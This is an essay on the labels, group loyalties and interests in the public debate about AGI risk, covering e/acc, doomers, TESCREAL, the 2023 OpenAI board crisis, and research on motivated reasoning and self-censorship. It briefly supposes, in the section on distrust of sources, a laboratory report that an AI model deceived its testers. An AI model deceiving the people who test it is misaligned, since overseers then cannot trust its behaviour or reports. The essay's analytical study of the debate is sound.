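# Labels, group loyalty and self-interest in the public debate about AGI and superintelligence

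## The labels, where they came from and who uses them

Researchers, company heads, investors and politicians disagree about how soon very capable artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive, how dangerous it might be and how fast anyone should build it. Since about 2022, they have also had a set of labels for the groups in this debate. Some groups chose their own labels, such as "effective accelerationist", while labels such as "doomer" and "decel" come mostly from opponents. Researchers can at least partly test whether these labels, and the loyalties and interests that go with them, change what people believe about the danger.

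Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. There is no agreed test for it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* lists this as one of several rival definitions. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. AI risk, in this debate, usually means the possibility that advanced AI causes large-scale harm, up to human extinction, though the term can also mean almost anything that might go wrong with a computer.

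The fourth term, p(doom), is a person's own judgement of how likely AI is to lead to extinction or a comparable catastrophe. TCG, a technology contractor whose blog has a glossary of AI slang, calls "What's your P(doom)?" a standard greeting among people who fear extinction. The number is easy to misread. Someone who says 10% thinks a good outcome is nine times as likely as a catastrophe, but plenty of people would still call her a doomer. Two people who both say 10% may also mean different outcomes (everyone dead, or humans alive but no longer in charge) or different time periods.

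### Accelerationist

This label has the longest documented history. In the early 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land and the group around him, the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, took up an idea from 1970s French theory that the way out of capitalism is to push its disruptive forces further instead of restraining them. Cunningham (2015) recounts in *A Marxist heresy?* that they mixed this idea with cyberpunk fiction and rave culture. Land later gave up the goal of escaping capitalism but still wanted to accelerate it.

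Benjamin Noys, a professor of critical theory and a critic of the idea, published a blog post called "Accelerationism" in October 2008, according to the online archive Monoskop, and used the word again in a 2010 book to attack certain French theorists. The University of Chichester's *Accelerated Times* credits Noys, who works there, with coining the word, though the encyclopedia article *Benjamin Noys* traces it back to the science-fiction author Roger Zelazny. In 2013 two left-wing theorists, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, adopted the term for their own programme, which was to take over capitalist technology for a society after capitalism. Noys objected and wrote a second book against this positive use. According to the same encyclopedia article, far-left and far-right extremists have since used the theory to justify breaking the existing order. A listener who knows that sense may think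 of it even when the speaker only means faster software.

The Silicon Valley version is called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its announcement to May 2022. The movement's best-known founder posted on Twitter, now X, as "Beff Jezos". In late 2023, Forbes revealed that he was Guillaume Verdon, whom Fortune (2023) describes as a former Google quantum computing engineer.

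Verdon's circle set out their reasoning in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which starts from physics. They argue that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy, and that life and intelligence are special cases of this tendency. They count capitalism as a form of intelligence too, because it moves resources towards the organisations that use them best. In their view, no planner can model a system this complicated, so people should let it adapt by itself and speed it up where they can. They call this following the "will of the universe". They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, and they dismiss the worry about an unconscious superintelligence because they think evolution would favour conscious ones.

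The argument is weak where it moves from what the universe favours to what people should want. A commenter under the post imagined a doctor who declines to treat a cancer because the patient's body would return useful nutrients to the ecosystem.

Verdon has been open about using persuasion. In an interview transcribed in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, he said that one has to "memetically engineer culture", because culture determines which technology people buy and vote for. The persuasion seems to have worked, at least among investors. The New Atlantis reports that the movement caught the attention of Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, among others, and that some admirers added "e/acc" to their display names as a sign of solidarity.

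Another was the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had "e/acc" in his Twitter bio, as Not Boring noted. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023, Andreessen (2023) declared a belief in accelerationism, which he defined as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". His argument is mostly economic. He says growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, but populations are shrinking and resources are limited, so only technology can keep growth going. He thinks free markets are the best way to get that technology. He expects AI to save lives, and he calls the deaths that a slowdown would cause "a form of murder". Here he assumes the point that the two sides dispute, since he counts the lives lost to a delay but gives no figure for the lives it might save.

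Andreessen also lists enemies. He describes "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" as names for one campaign of demoralization, and lists deceleration separately. He says the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but then attributes "resentment, bitterness, and rage" to the people who hold those ideas. His list of "patron saints" begins with @BasedBeffJezos and includes Nick Land.

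### Doomer and decel

"Doomer" is older than the AI debate. In the 2000s, members of online forums about peak oil used it for people who expected industrial society to collapse, sometimes including themselves. Around 2018 it became the name of a cartoon figure, a despondent young man in a black beanie, one of a family of internet characters with names modelled on "boomer". No one person coined the AI sense of the word, which is someone who thinks that advanced AI may well end in catastrophe. People who think this call themselves doomers much less often than their opponents call them that. Some speakers reserve the word for people whose p(doom), or estimated probability of catastrophe, is 80% or more, while others apply it to anyone who worries about AI.

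"Decel" is short for decelerationist. Its inventor is also unknown, but e/acc's founding notes of July 2022 already included replies to "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists". TCG marks "decel" as a slur and defines it as someone who advocates safety, regulation or a pause in AI development. These are three different positions. A person can want independent tests of powerful models without wanting slower progress, even though the tests might slow it.

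### d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tried to avoid this choice in November 2023 with a 10,000-word reply to Andreessen, as Fortune (2023) reported. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agrees that delaying technology is very harmful, but makes an exception for AI, which he considers fundamentally different from other technology and deserving of unusual care. He named his position d/acc, for defensive, or perhaps decentralized or differential, acceleration. He proposes speeding up technologies that protect people, such as cybersecurity and defences against disease, ahead of those that help an attacker.

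Buterin complained that both camps had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power", as quoted in Unchained, a cryptocurrency publication. The physicist Michael Nielsen read the essay the week it came out. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), he saw it as a synthesis of ideas that people usually set against each other, one that did not reduce to "stop", "slow down" or "go faster". But the name is a variation on e/acc, so anyone who uses it first has to explain which accelerationists they don't belong with.

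### Booster, AI ethics and effective altruist

"Booster" is an old American word for a person who talks up his town or team. Critics of the AI industry apply it to people who talk up AI, and hardly anyone uses it to describe themselves. Taken literally, it means someone who thinks the technology is or soon will be very capable and very useful, but it is an insult because it also hints that the person has something to sell.

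Researchers who work on harms that AI systems already do, such as discrimination in hiring or policing, call their field "AI ethics". The name causes trouble when it is contrasted with "AI safety". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces this contrast through a quarrel in March 2023. An open letter with over 30,000 signatories asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and other researchers answered that the letter distracted from present harms. Bristow and colleagues point out that both labels mislead, because concern for people in the distant future is also an ethical position, and bias is a safety problem for somebody whom the police arrest because of a biased program.

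Effective altruists also chose their own label. Members of two Oxford charities voted for "effective altruism" in 2011, when they needed a name for a joint organisation. The term literally refers to the view that people who want to do good should use evidence and calculation to do as much of it as possible. Many effective altruists work on AI risk, and others on poverty or the treatment of animals. The philosopher William MacAskill connects the movement to AI by arguing, in the British magazine Prospect's summary, that future generations could be enormously numerous, so even a small chance that AI destroys them would matter as much as climate change. People who hear the label also tend to think of Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, who defrauded the customers of his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Opponents of AI warnings took up the label again in September 2026.

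### TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for "Transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalist ideology, Effective Altruism, and Longtermism" (DAIR, *TESCREAL*). DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, dates the acronym to 2023. Gebru and Torres came up with it while Torres was editing a series on eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. Their paper appeared in the journal First Monday in 2024.

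DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises Gebru and Torres's historical and moral argument that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Their target is a set of ideologies, and Globaia notes in its guide to the paper that not everyone associated with them holds every view in the set. Bristow and colleagues report critics' objection that the acronym lumps together distinct ideas, and that the case for preventing an AI catastrophe doesn't depend on what else its advocates believe. That objection seems right about the danger itself, but it doesn't address the historical claim.

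Unusually for these labels, TESCREAL covers both of the camps that fight each other on X, since effective altruists and admirers of technological acceleration can both find themselves in its list. Gebru and Torres meant the term as criticism, but Andreessen embraced "TESCREAList", as Prospect reported. "Accelerationist" also began as criticism before supporters adopted it.

### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

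On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, then suggested to staff that the removal had been necessary to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that some employees concluded Altman had been going too fast. It also reports that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, later told them the decision had nothing to do with safety practices. In March 2024 OpenAI published the findings of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development.

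Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on X on the Saturday, before any review. He also reposted a thread started by Matt Parlmer, who heads a Michigan company and told "doomer people" that everybody was now ready to "bounce you out of polite sane person company". Beff Jezos wrote "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." and advised his followers to make sure that their boards were friendly to e/acc. Lichtenberg (2023) had reported all of this in Fortune by Sunday afternoon, in *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*. He added that a tension between accelerationists and doomers had been part of OpenAI's structure before it became an open conflict that week.

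The same weekend, The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* described a split between "doomers" and "boomers", who were roughly the boosters. By Monday, a Korean newspaper had repeated both words, in The Asia Business Daily's *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War*. On American radio, NPR's *People disagree about the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* used them too, and the host first explained that "boomers" did not mean baby boomers.

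The meaning of "doomer" changed as the word spread. Lichtenberg uses it for people who worry that AI threatens humanity's existence. The Economist uses it for people who believe this and "hence" want stricter regulation, so its definition includes a policy position as well as a forecast. In the Korean version, doomers call for a slower pace. On NPR, David Kiron of MIT Sloan Management Review described doomers as people who see technical problems, sinister uses, and damage to human creativity, learning and relationships, but he did not mention extinction. When the host asked whether the US government was a doomer, Kiron placed it somewhere on the line.

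This story won even though the board had said something else. The Australian site Crikey suggested a plausible reason at the time. Commentators had little information about the firing, so they fell back on the existing fight between optimists and doomers. The Free Press later retold the four days as an ideological contest with effective altruists on one side. In a blog post of 27 November, Cory Doctorow complained that the affair had forced "a genuinely absurd debate" on millions of normal people, and in the same passage he defined effective altruists as doomers. Pam (2024) passed the post on to a mailing list in *The real AI fight*.

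The division into boomers and doomers left out people who doubted that AGI was near. Helfrich, writing for the University of Edinburgh, objected that both groups believe AGI is just around the corner. Because these are only a handful of articles, and journalists had printed "doomer" before, they show how the words moved from X to the general press but not how many readers adopted them.

The table lists the literal claims next to what people usually add to them. The last column is based on usage like that described above, not on a survey.

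| Label | Chosen or imposed | Literal claim | What hearers usually add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist, e/acc | First a critic's word, then chosen | Faster technological development does more good than harm | Indifference to human survival; for some, political extremism |
| Doomer | Mostly imposed | Advanced AI may well end in catastrophe | Certainty of doom, a gloomy temperament, a wish to ban AI |
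| Decel | Imposed | AI development should go more slowly | Hostility to technology in general |
| d/acc | Chosen | Protective technology should come first, and AI needs unusual care | A halfway house between e/acc and the doomers |
| Booster | Imposed | AI is or soon will be very capable and useful | Something to sell |
| AI ethics | Chosen | AI systems already harm people, and developers are responsible | Indifference to future dangers; left-wing politics |
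| Effective altruist | Chosen | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | Doomer; Bankman-Fried |
| TESCREAL | Imposed, though Andreessen embraced it | Ideologies with roots in eugenics drive the pursuit of AGI | Everyone in the field holds all seven |

### What counts as distortion

Distortion is a gap, caused by labels, loyalties or interests, between what people come to believe about a claim and what the evidence and the claim itself support. It is not distortion when people are wrong about AI because they know little about it, or when two careful people look at the same evidence and arrive at a p(doom) of 2% and of 40%, as can happen. An interest in a claim does not make it false, so a chief executive who profits from a warning may still be right about the danger.

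Labels can cause misunderstanding when several claims merge under one word. Someone who learned from the radio that doomers worry about creativity will misjudge a doomer who talks about extinction, and someone who thinks "decel" means an enemy of technology will misread a proposal for testing as opposition to technology.

People can also weigh evidence unevenly. Someone with "e/acc" beside their name has a reason to look for flaws in a study that reports dangerous behaviour and to accept uncritically a study that reports none. Someone whose friends all expect catastrophe has a reason to do the opposite.

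Companies, investors and donors pay for some people to write, travel and testify, so the public hears those people more often than others. Interests can therefore affect the debate through the selection of speakers, which is harder to detect than lying because every one of them may be sincere.

Finally, people can keep silent. An engineer who read in November 2023 that doomers were about to lose their place in polite company had a reason to keep his worries to himself. An employee of a safety organisation who privately thinks the danger is overblown may also have a reason to keep quiet. When such people stay silent, outsiders mistake the views they still hear for the whole range of opinion. Parlmer's post is evidence of this pressure, but not evidence that anyone gave in to it.

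## Theory: how a label or a loyalty can change what people believe

### Sixteen positions and two labels

A person can answer yes or no to each of these four questions. Will anyone build AGI within ten years? Would it be hard to control unless somebody first solves problems that are still open? Would slowing down help? Should governments compel companies to slow down? The answers can be combined into 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible positions.

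Four of the sixteen combinations are very rare, because hardly anyone thinks that a slowdown would do no good and that governments should force one anyway. Sensible people could hold any of the other twelve. An engineer may think that AGI is forty years away and will be very hard to control, but that slowing down now is pointless because nobody knows yet what to test. An economist may expect AGI in five years, think it won't be very hard to control, and still want a slowdown so that workers have time to adjust. A libertarian may fear AGI as much as anyone but oppose a compulsory slowdown because she fears even more what governments would do with the power.

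In the popular picture, a "doomer" answers yes to all four questions, while an "accelerationist" expects AGI soon and answers no to the other three. A hearer who knows only these two labels sorts each person under the nearer one and assumes they hold all the views that go with it. This makes the hearer completely right about 2 of the 16 possible positions. Averaged over all 16, the hearer gets 1.25 of the four answers wrong. Someone guessing at random would get 2 wrong on average, so the labels carry some information, but not much.

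He does worst on timing. In the popular picture, at least, doomers and accelerationists both expect AGI soon. He therefore has no category for a person who doesn't, and he gets the timing wrong in all eight positions that begin with a "no". This count quantifies Helfrich's complaint about "boomers" and "doomers".

Such a listener also argues badly. He tells the engineer that AGI is decades off and thinks he has refuted her, though she already agreed with him. If there is still no AGI in 2036, he may conclude that controlling it was never going to be a problem, which doesn't follow.

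A related mistake is to infer people's views from whom they dislike. A blog post called *what the haters hate* (2018) accuses the journalist Ezra Klein of assuming that people on the right who can't stand social-justice activists must oppose racial and gender equality. The same inference can fail in the AI debate, because a person can find AI safety researchers insufferable and still share their estimate of the danger.

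People sometimes use a label without making any claim. In *Ethnic Tension And Meaningless Arguments* (2014), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander points out that a person can call himself "pro-Israel" without holding any particular factual belief about Israel or supporting any of its policies. He may only be showing which side he supports. People can use "pro-AI" and "anti-AI" in the same way, and then no evidence could count against either label.

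### When a belief becomes a badge

In all these cases a hearer is wrong about somebody else, but a label may also affect the person who wears it. In *Keep Your Identity Small* (2009), Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, asked why people have such useless arguments about religion and politics and much better ones about, say, the programming language Javascript. He thought it was because people make religion and politics part of who they are. An argument about a recent battle will probably turn ugly if citizens of the countries that fought it take part, but an argument about a Bronze Age battle won't, because nobody knows which side to be on. He didn't think the cause was a lack of answers, since some political questions plainly have them, such as what a policy will cost.

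So a shouting match is some evidence about the people shouting, but very little evidence about whether the question has an answer. Graham advised adopting as few labels as possible: "The more labels you have for yourself, the dumber they make you." He thanked Sam Altman, among others, for reading a draft of the essay.

Graham offers examples but no data, and he overstates his case when he says that people can "never" argue fruitfully about their identity, since people do sometimes leave churches and parties because of an argument. In *Shape Your Identity Or It Will Shape You*, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman agrees that people get defensive when someone challenges their identity, but he objects that nobody can do without one.

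Two years before Graham, Eliezer Yudkowsky described how loyalty changes the way people treat arguments. He is now one of the best-known people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, but his essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer* is about ordinary politics. "Arguments are soldiers," he wrote. Once people know which side they are on, they feel they must support every argument for it and attack every argument against it, and anyone who concedes a point seems to be helping the enemy. In the AI debate, this would mean that a researcher doesn't correct a frightening story about a chatbot that she knows is misleading, because it helps her side, and an investor doesn't challenge a figure for the cost of regulation that he knows is made up. The public would then miss the corrections that these two people were best placed to make.

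Alexander's *The Ideology Is Not The Movement* suggests why people can care so much about one belief. In his account, people who already resemble one another gather around a "rallying flag", usually a belief, an event or an activity. They then develop their own heroes, jokes, grievances and villains, which after a while hold the group together more than the flag does. One of his examples is the Robbers Cave experiment, in which researchers took 22 boys from Oklahoma City to a summer camp and divided them into two groups of 11. The groups were hostile almost as soon as they learned of each other. When one group, the Eagles, won a game, they decided that they had won through prayer and that the other group, the Rattlers, had lost because they swore, so the Eagles gave up swearing. Someone who arrived at that point might have mistaken the difference over swearing for the cause of the hostility,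 which had come first.

The flag still matters because it marks who belongs. Alexander imagines an evangelical Christian whose friends, best memories and hopes of marriage all come from church, and who then hears a convincing argument that God probably doesn't exist. If she and everyone like her accept it, the community will eventually dissolve. Alexander thinks such people deserve pity, and says it is unfortunate that some questions with correct answers also serve as flags.

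AI risk could become a question of this kind. A researcher might join a circle of people worried about AI because she finds their arguments strong. Five years later, her friends, flatmates and employer all come from this circle. If new evidence then lowers her p(doom) from 40% to 5% and she says so, people will take it as a sign that she is leaving. A start-up founder whose investors like the "e/acc" beside his name has the same problem if he begins to worry about AI.

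Alexander also applies his idea to his own group, the rationalists, who met through Yudkowsky's writings on the website Less Wrong. Outsiders keep asking what rationalists believe, and he jokingly answers that they believe Yudkowsky is "the rightful caliph". Many of them don't expect a technological singularity. The economist Arnold Kling makes a similar point about American politics in *Three Axes as Tribal Rallying Flags*, where he writes that people's real belief systems are much more complex than the flags they rally around. So it would be rash to infer someone's p(doom) from the people they socialize with.

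### Motivated reasoning and the gun-control table

In motivated reasoning, people weigh evidence to reach a conclusion they already want, usually without noticing. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in a classic 1990 review that people can't believe whatever they like, because they need reasons that seem sound to them, but that their wishes affect which reasons they look for and which they accept.

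The legal scholar Dan Kahan proposed a version of this called identity-protective cognition, in which the motive is to stay in good standing with one's group. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that an ordinary citizen loses nothing by being wrong about climate change, because her own vote and purchases are too small to affect the climate. But if she disagrees with her friends and neighbours about it, she may lose their trust, and perhaps even work. It therefore makes sense for her to believe what they believe. When everyone does this, citizens can't agree on facts the country needs, and everyone is worse off.

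This comparison works less well for some of the people who matter most in AI. A chief executive who decides whether to release a model, or a senator who writes the law, can do a lot of damage by being wrong. They may still engage in motivated reasoning, but the argument that being wrong has no consequences for them doesn't apply.

In the spring of 2013, Kahan and colleagues tested the idea by giving 1,111 American adults a small table of made-up results. Some people saw a trial of a skin cream and had to work out whether the rashes of patients who used it were more likely to get better or worse. Others saw a comparison of cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and had to work out whether crime was more likely to rise or fall in the cities with a ban. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some people, so that the same numbers supported opposite conclusions.

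The sum is harder than it looks. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example with these fictional numbers:

| | Cities where crime increased | Cities where crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Most people notice that 223 is bigger than the 75 beside it or the 107 below it, and decide that gun control increases crime. The correct method is to compare proportions. Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with gun control (about 75%) and in 107 of the 128 without it (about 84%), so on these numbers the cities with gun control did better.

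In the experiment, 59% of all participants got the answer wrong. On the skin cream question, people who were good with numbers did much better than the rest, and Democrats did about as well as Republicans. Politics made a difference only on the gun ban question. Among people who had answered three questions correctly on a numeracy test, those whose politics fitted the right answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics fitted the wrong one. The gap was 45 points among people who had answered seven correctly.

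Kahan and colleagues suggest that highly numerate people accept the easy answer if they like it and check the calculation only if they don't. If so, being good with numbers makes people more partisan. This became the famous part of the study, and it is uncomfortable for AI researchers, nearly all of whom are highly numerate. But the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been quite small.

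The famous finding, that numerate people are more partisan in how they read the table, hasn't held up well. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans from a representative panel and five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes. People were still 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numerate people did better whether or not they liked the answer, and they showed no extra partisanship. On gun control the pattern was reversed, with politics making a difference of 19 points among the less numerate half and about 2 points among the more numerate half. By a count from the paper's references, one independent team, in Australia, had previously reproduced the original finding, while six had failed to and three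 had mixed results. In one of these earlier studies, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues tested 746 Western Europeans on the subject of immigration and found no extra polarisation among the numerate.

Research on other topics is also mixed. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found that people judged fictitious climate studies in line with their attitudes, but the data were inconclusive about whether numeracy changed this. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook looked at a range of scientific controversies that are supposed to divide Americans by party, and found little partisan disagreement on most of them and very little motivated reasoning.

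Identity does seem to affect how people read evidence, but the effect is modest, and the claim that it is strongest in the cleverest people now looks doubtful. None of these experiments was about AI. Kahan and colleagues stress that very few facts ever become symbols of a group. Americans don't split by party over antibiotics or the radiation from mobile phones, for example, and AI risk could in principle also avoid becoming a symbol of a group.

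### Two readers and one warning

When two people read the same news and disagree more afterwards, often neither of them is biased. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, a review of research on why Americans disagree about climate change, concludes that the evidence fits bias and another explanation equally well. In the other explanation, people are trying to get the facts right but differ in which sources they find credible.

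The arithmetic behind this uses a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly evidence favours a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged. To update a probability, we convert it to odds, multiply by the ratio, and convert the result back to a probability.

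Suppose two readers both think there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, which is odds of 0.25. The head of an AI company then warns that AI might cause one. The first reader thinks the warning is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, because people don't usually criticize their own product without a reason. Her odds rise to 0.25 × 4 = 1, or a probability of 50%. The second reader thinks companies call their products dangerous to advertise how powerful they are, and that a company with something alarming to hide would keep quiet. He therefore thinks the warning is only half as likely if the danger is real, and his odds fall to 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, or a probability of about 11%.

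They started with the same estimate, saw the same news and made no arithmetic errors, yet their estimates are now 39 percentage points apart. After three such warnings, if each counted as separate evidence, she would be at 94% and he would be at 3%. They disagree about why company heads issue warnings, which they could investigate.

If the second reader thinks a warning makes danger less likely, he must also think silence makes it more likely. Suppose he thinks companies would warn the public 40% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it weren't. Then a company's silence should raise his probability that the danger is real from 20% to about 43%. If a year of silence also reassures him, he is dismissing the danger because he doesn't want to believe in it, not because of his theory. The first reader is inconsistent in the same way if she takes warnings as proof of danger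 and silence as proof of a cover-up.

Distrust of the source can drive people apart in a slightly different way. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) contains a formula for someone who isn't sure that the reported evidence is real:

new belief = (belief if the evidence is real × trust) + (belief if it isn't × (1 − trust))

Trust here means the probability a reader assigns, after hearing a report, to the evidence being real. Suppose a laboratory reports that its model deceived the people testing it. A reader who puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 20% thinks this result had an 80% chance of turning up if AI is dangerous and a 20% chance if it isn't. If he were certain of the result, he would raise his estimate of the danger to 50%, and if he were certain that it never happened, he would lower it to about 6%. At 60% trust, his estimate rises to 32%. At 10% trust, it falls to about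 10%, half of what it was, because the report has made him doubt the result more than he did before. That response is rather extreme, and in a milder version, which the philosophers O'Connor and Weatherall also studied, people who distrust a source that much ignore it.

In the factionalization model, people who agree on one subject come to trust each other on other subjects too. This produces groups whose members share opinions on unrelated questions, even though nobody in the model is protecting an identity. So if people with a high p(doom) also agree with each other about government regulation, the cause could be loyalty, but they could also be reading the same few authors, whom they have good reason to trust.

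Work cited in *Scientific Polarization* (2017) shows that two rational people can move in opposite directions on the same evidence if they start with different background beliefs. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that when there are several issues, public information can drive rational people to opposite extremes on every issue and make each person's views line up across issues. So a divided public doesn't prove bias, even when people's views line up in this way. But Danenberg also proves that some stronger kinds of polarisation, which go beyond people's beliefs about each issue taken singly, can't arise among rational people.

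### Silence

Social pressure can also lead people to misstate what they want or think. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) explains how a society can appear to support something that most of its members privately dislike, and then suddenly turn against it.

A label can silence a whole group by making one member a little more cautious. Suppose ten engineers in an office all worry privately about the model they are building. The first will speak up unprompted, the second after hearing one colleague, the third after hearing two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs to hear all nine others. All ten end up speaking. Now suppose the first engineer reads a post about "doomer people" losing their place in polite company and decides to wait until someone else begins. Then nobody speaks. An outsider would see unanimous concern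 in the first case and none in the second, although the other nine engineers have not changed at all.

In a 1994 essay on self-censorship, the economist Glenn Loury considered how people respond when listeners judge their motives by their words. He argued that if most people who say a certain thing have bad motives, people with good motives will stop saying it to avoid being mistaken for them. The silence of those with good motives then makes the listeners' suspicion more accurate.

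Suppose 30 people at a safety organisation would be willing to say that the danger is overblown. Twenty are conscientious researchers and ten don't care about safety at all. The chance that the remark comes from someone who doesn't care is then one in three. If 15 of the researchers decide to keep quiet, the chance rises to two in three, and the remaining five have even more reason to keep quiet too. This can happen without anyone at the organisation being punished. Loury's argument also suggests that when an insult such as "decel" sticks, people who only want safety tests learn what kind of people others will associate them with.

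The AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) treat silence of this general kind as a danger in its own right. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* sets out ways in which AI could lead to human extinction, and lists "discourse impairment" under "hazardous social conditions", alongside unsafe development races, economic displacement of humans and human enfeeblement. It might belong on that list because, if the people who would notice a problem first don't dare to mention it, or if nobody takes them seriously when they do, everyone else will find out later than they need to.

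Critch and Krueger also tried to explain why technical researchers had written so little about extinction by 2020. One reason they gave was that the idea first became popular through science fiction and journalists kept mentioning the films, which put some academics off. This explanation is plausible, but it is the judgement of two people in the field, who didn't measure how many academics kept quiet or what those academics would have said.

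### Whether to use the labels at all

People need labels because they don't have time to ask every speaker four questions, let alone forty. The calculation with sixteen positions also understated how accurate labels can be, because it treated all the positions as equally common. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people in the debate hold either the full doomer package or the full accelerationist package, and that the other 20 are spread evenly over the remaining fourteen positions. A listener who knows only the two labels would then get an average of about 0.3 of the four answers wrong per person, instead of 1.25, which is excellent for a shortcut.

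Labels also help people find each other. People who want to campaign about a worry, or just meet others who share it, need a name for it. Alexander once thought tribalism was stupid and should be got rid of, but he changed his mind when he noticed how much trust and practical help people get from belonging to a group. A researcher who worries about AI in a town where nobody else does may keep thinking clearly about it for longer if she has company.

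A label turns a person's conclusion into a trait. It is much harder to take back "I'm a doomer" than to revise "On the evidence I have seen, I think this is likely to go badly." The word "doomer" also comes mostly from opponents, and there is no agreed level of pessimism that makes someone one. The label creates a group of non-doomers too, which gives a side to people who had never thought of themselves as having one.

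The alternative to a label is to describe the view, as in "people who put the risk above 80%" or "people who want a licence for large training runs". These phrases are clumsy, but it is harder to dismiss someone with them, and they bring the conversation back to a number or a proposal that people can dispute.

The two cases conflict less than they seem to. A label is a reasonable first guess about a stranger's views, but it shouldn't replace listening once he starts to speak. Labels also fail where accuracy would matter most, with people who combine views from both sides, since they are often the ones who could tell each side something new. The defence from accuracy has another weakness, because a label can become accurate partly by helping to produce the views it predicts. If everyone who mentions extinction is treated as an enemy of technology, a woman who mentions it may find that only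 people who want to ban AI will still talk to her, and after a few years she may agree with them.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

These mechanisms look much alike from the outside, and what each one explains could also have a more innocent explanation. People may misjudge what a "doomer" believes because they take the label as a description, or because they know nothing about AI and would have misjudged anyone. A researcher could test this by showing two random groups the same statement by the same person, attaching the label in only one group, and asking both groups what she thinks about questions she didn't mention. The group that saw the label will attribute more views to her that she doesn't hold if the label is causing the mistakes, whereas both groups will do equally badly if the cause is ignorance.

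Loyalty to a group is hard to distinguish from honest agreement with it when the evidence supports the group's position. The difference is easier to see when the group's leaders reverse their position without new evidence, because loyal members will follow them, while members who were persuaded by the old arguments mostly won't. Similarly, if a safety researcher loses invitations after lowering her p(doom), but a colleague who changes his mind about an equally important technical question doesn't, then the group is treating p(doom) as a sign of loyalty.

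*The Fake News Effect* (2020) provides a good test of motivated reasoning. Participants answered a factual question with a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received either a message that the true answer was higher or one that it was lower, and judged whether the source was honest or false. Since they had considered both directions equally likely, the message gave them no information about the source's honesty, so someone who only wanted the truth should trust both messages equally. But participants put more trust in messages that favoured their party, and they changed their guesses accordingly.

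That result is also a problem for the more charitable account, because it means people may trust different sources partly because of what those sources tell them. The researchers could easily run a version about AI. They could ask what share of AI experts expect a catastrophe, or how often a model deceived its testers in a published trial, and see whether worried and unworried people trust the high and the low messages equally.

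Silence is the simplest of the four to detect, at least in principle. A researcher can ask a company's employees what they think of the danger, once with their names attached and once anonymously. If the answers match, the agreement is real. If many more or many fewer employees say they are worried when they are anonymous, the difference shows how much they have been keeping to themselves.

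## Studies of texts: what two-camp language merges and leaves out

Several scholars have studied the AI debate by reading what its participants write. Their studies can show what a speech or manifesto lumps together and leaves out, but not what readers took from it, because none of the scholars asked any readers.

### AI ethics and AI safety

Bristow and colleagues describe the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety to talk people out of it. They capitalize "Ethics" and "Alignment" when they mean the stereotypes. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want.) The stereotypical Ethics researcher cares about bias, inequality and badly treated workers, thinks these problems have social causes, and dismisses the recent excitement about AI as hype. The stereotypical Alignment researcher cares about extinction, thinks the problem is technical, and thinks the excitement is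 justified.

They then collect what each side has said about the other. Critics of AI safety have called it a fetish, a pseudo-religion and a worry about "problems that it would be nice to have". People in AI safety have dismissed the other side's concerns as "pet issues" or as a fight over status.

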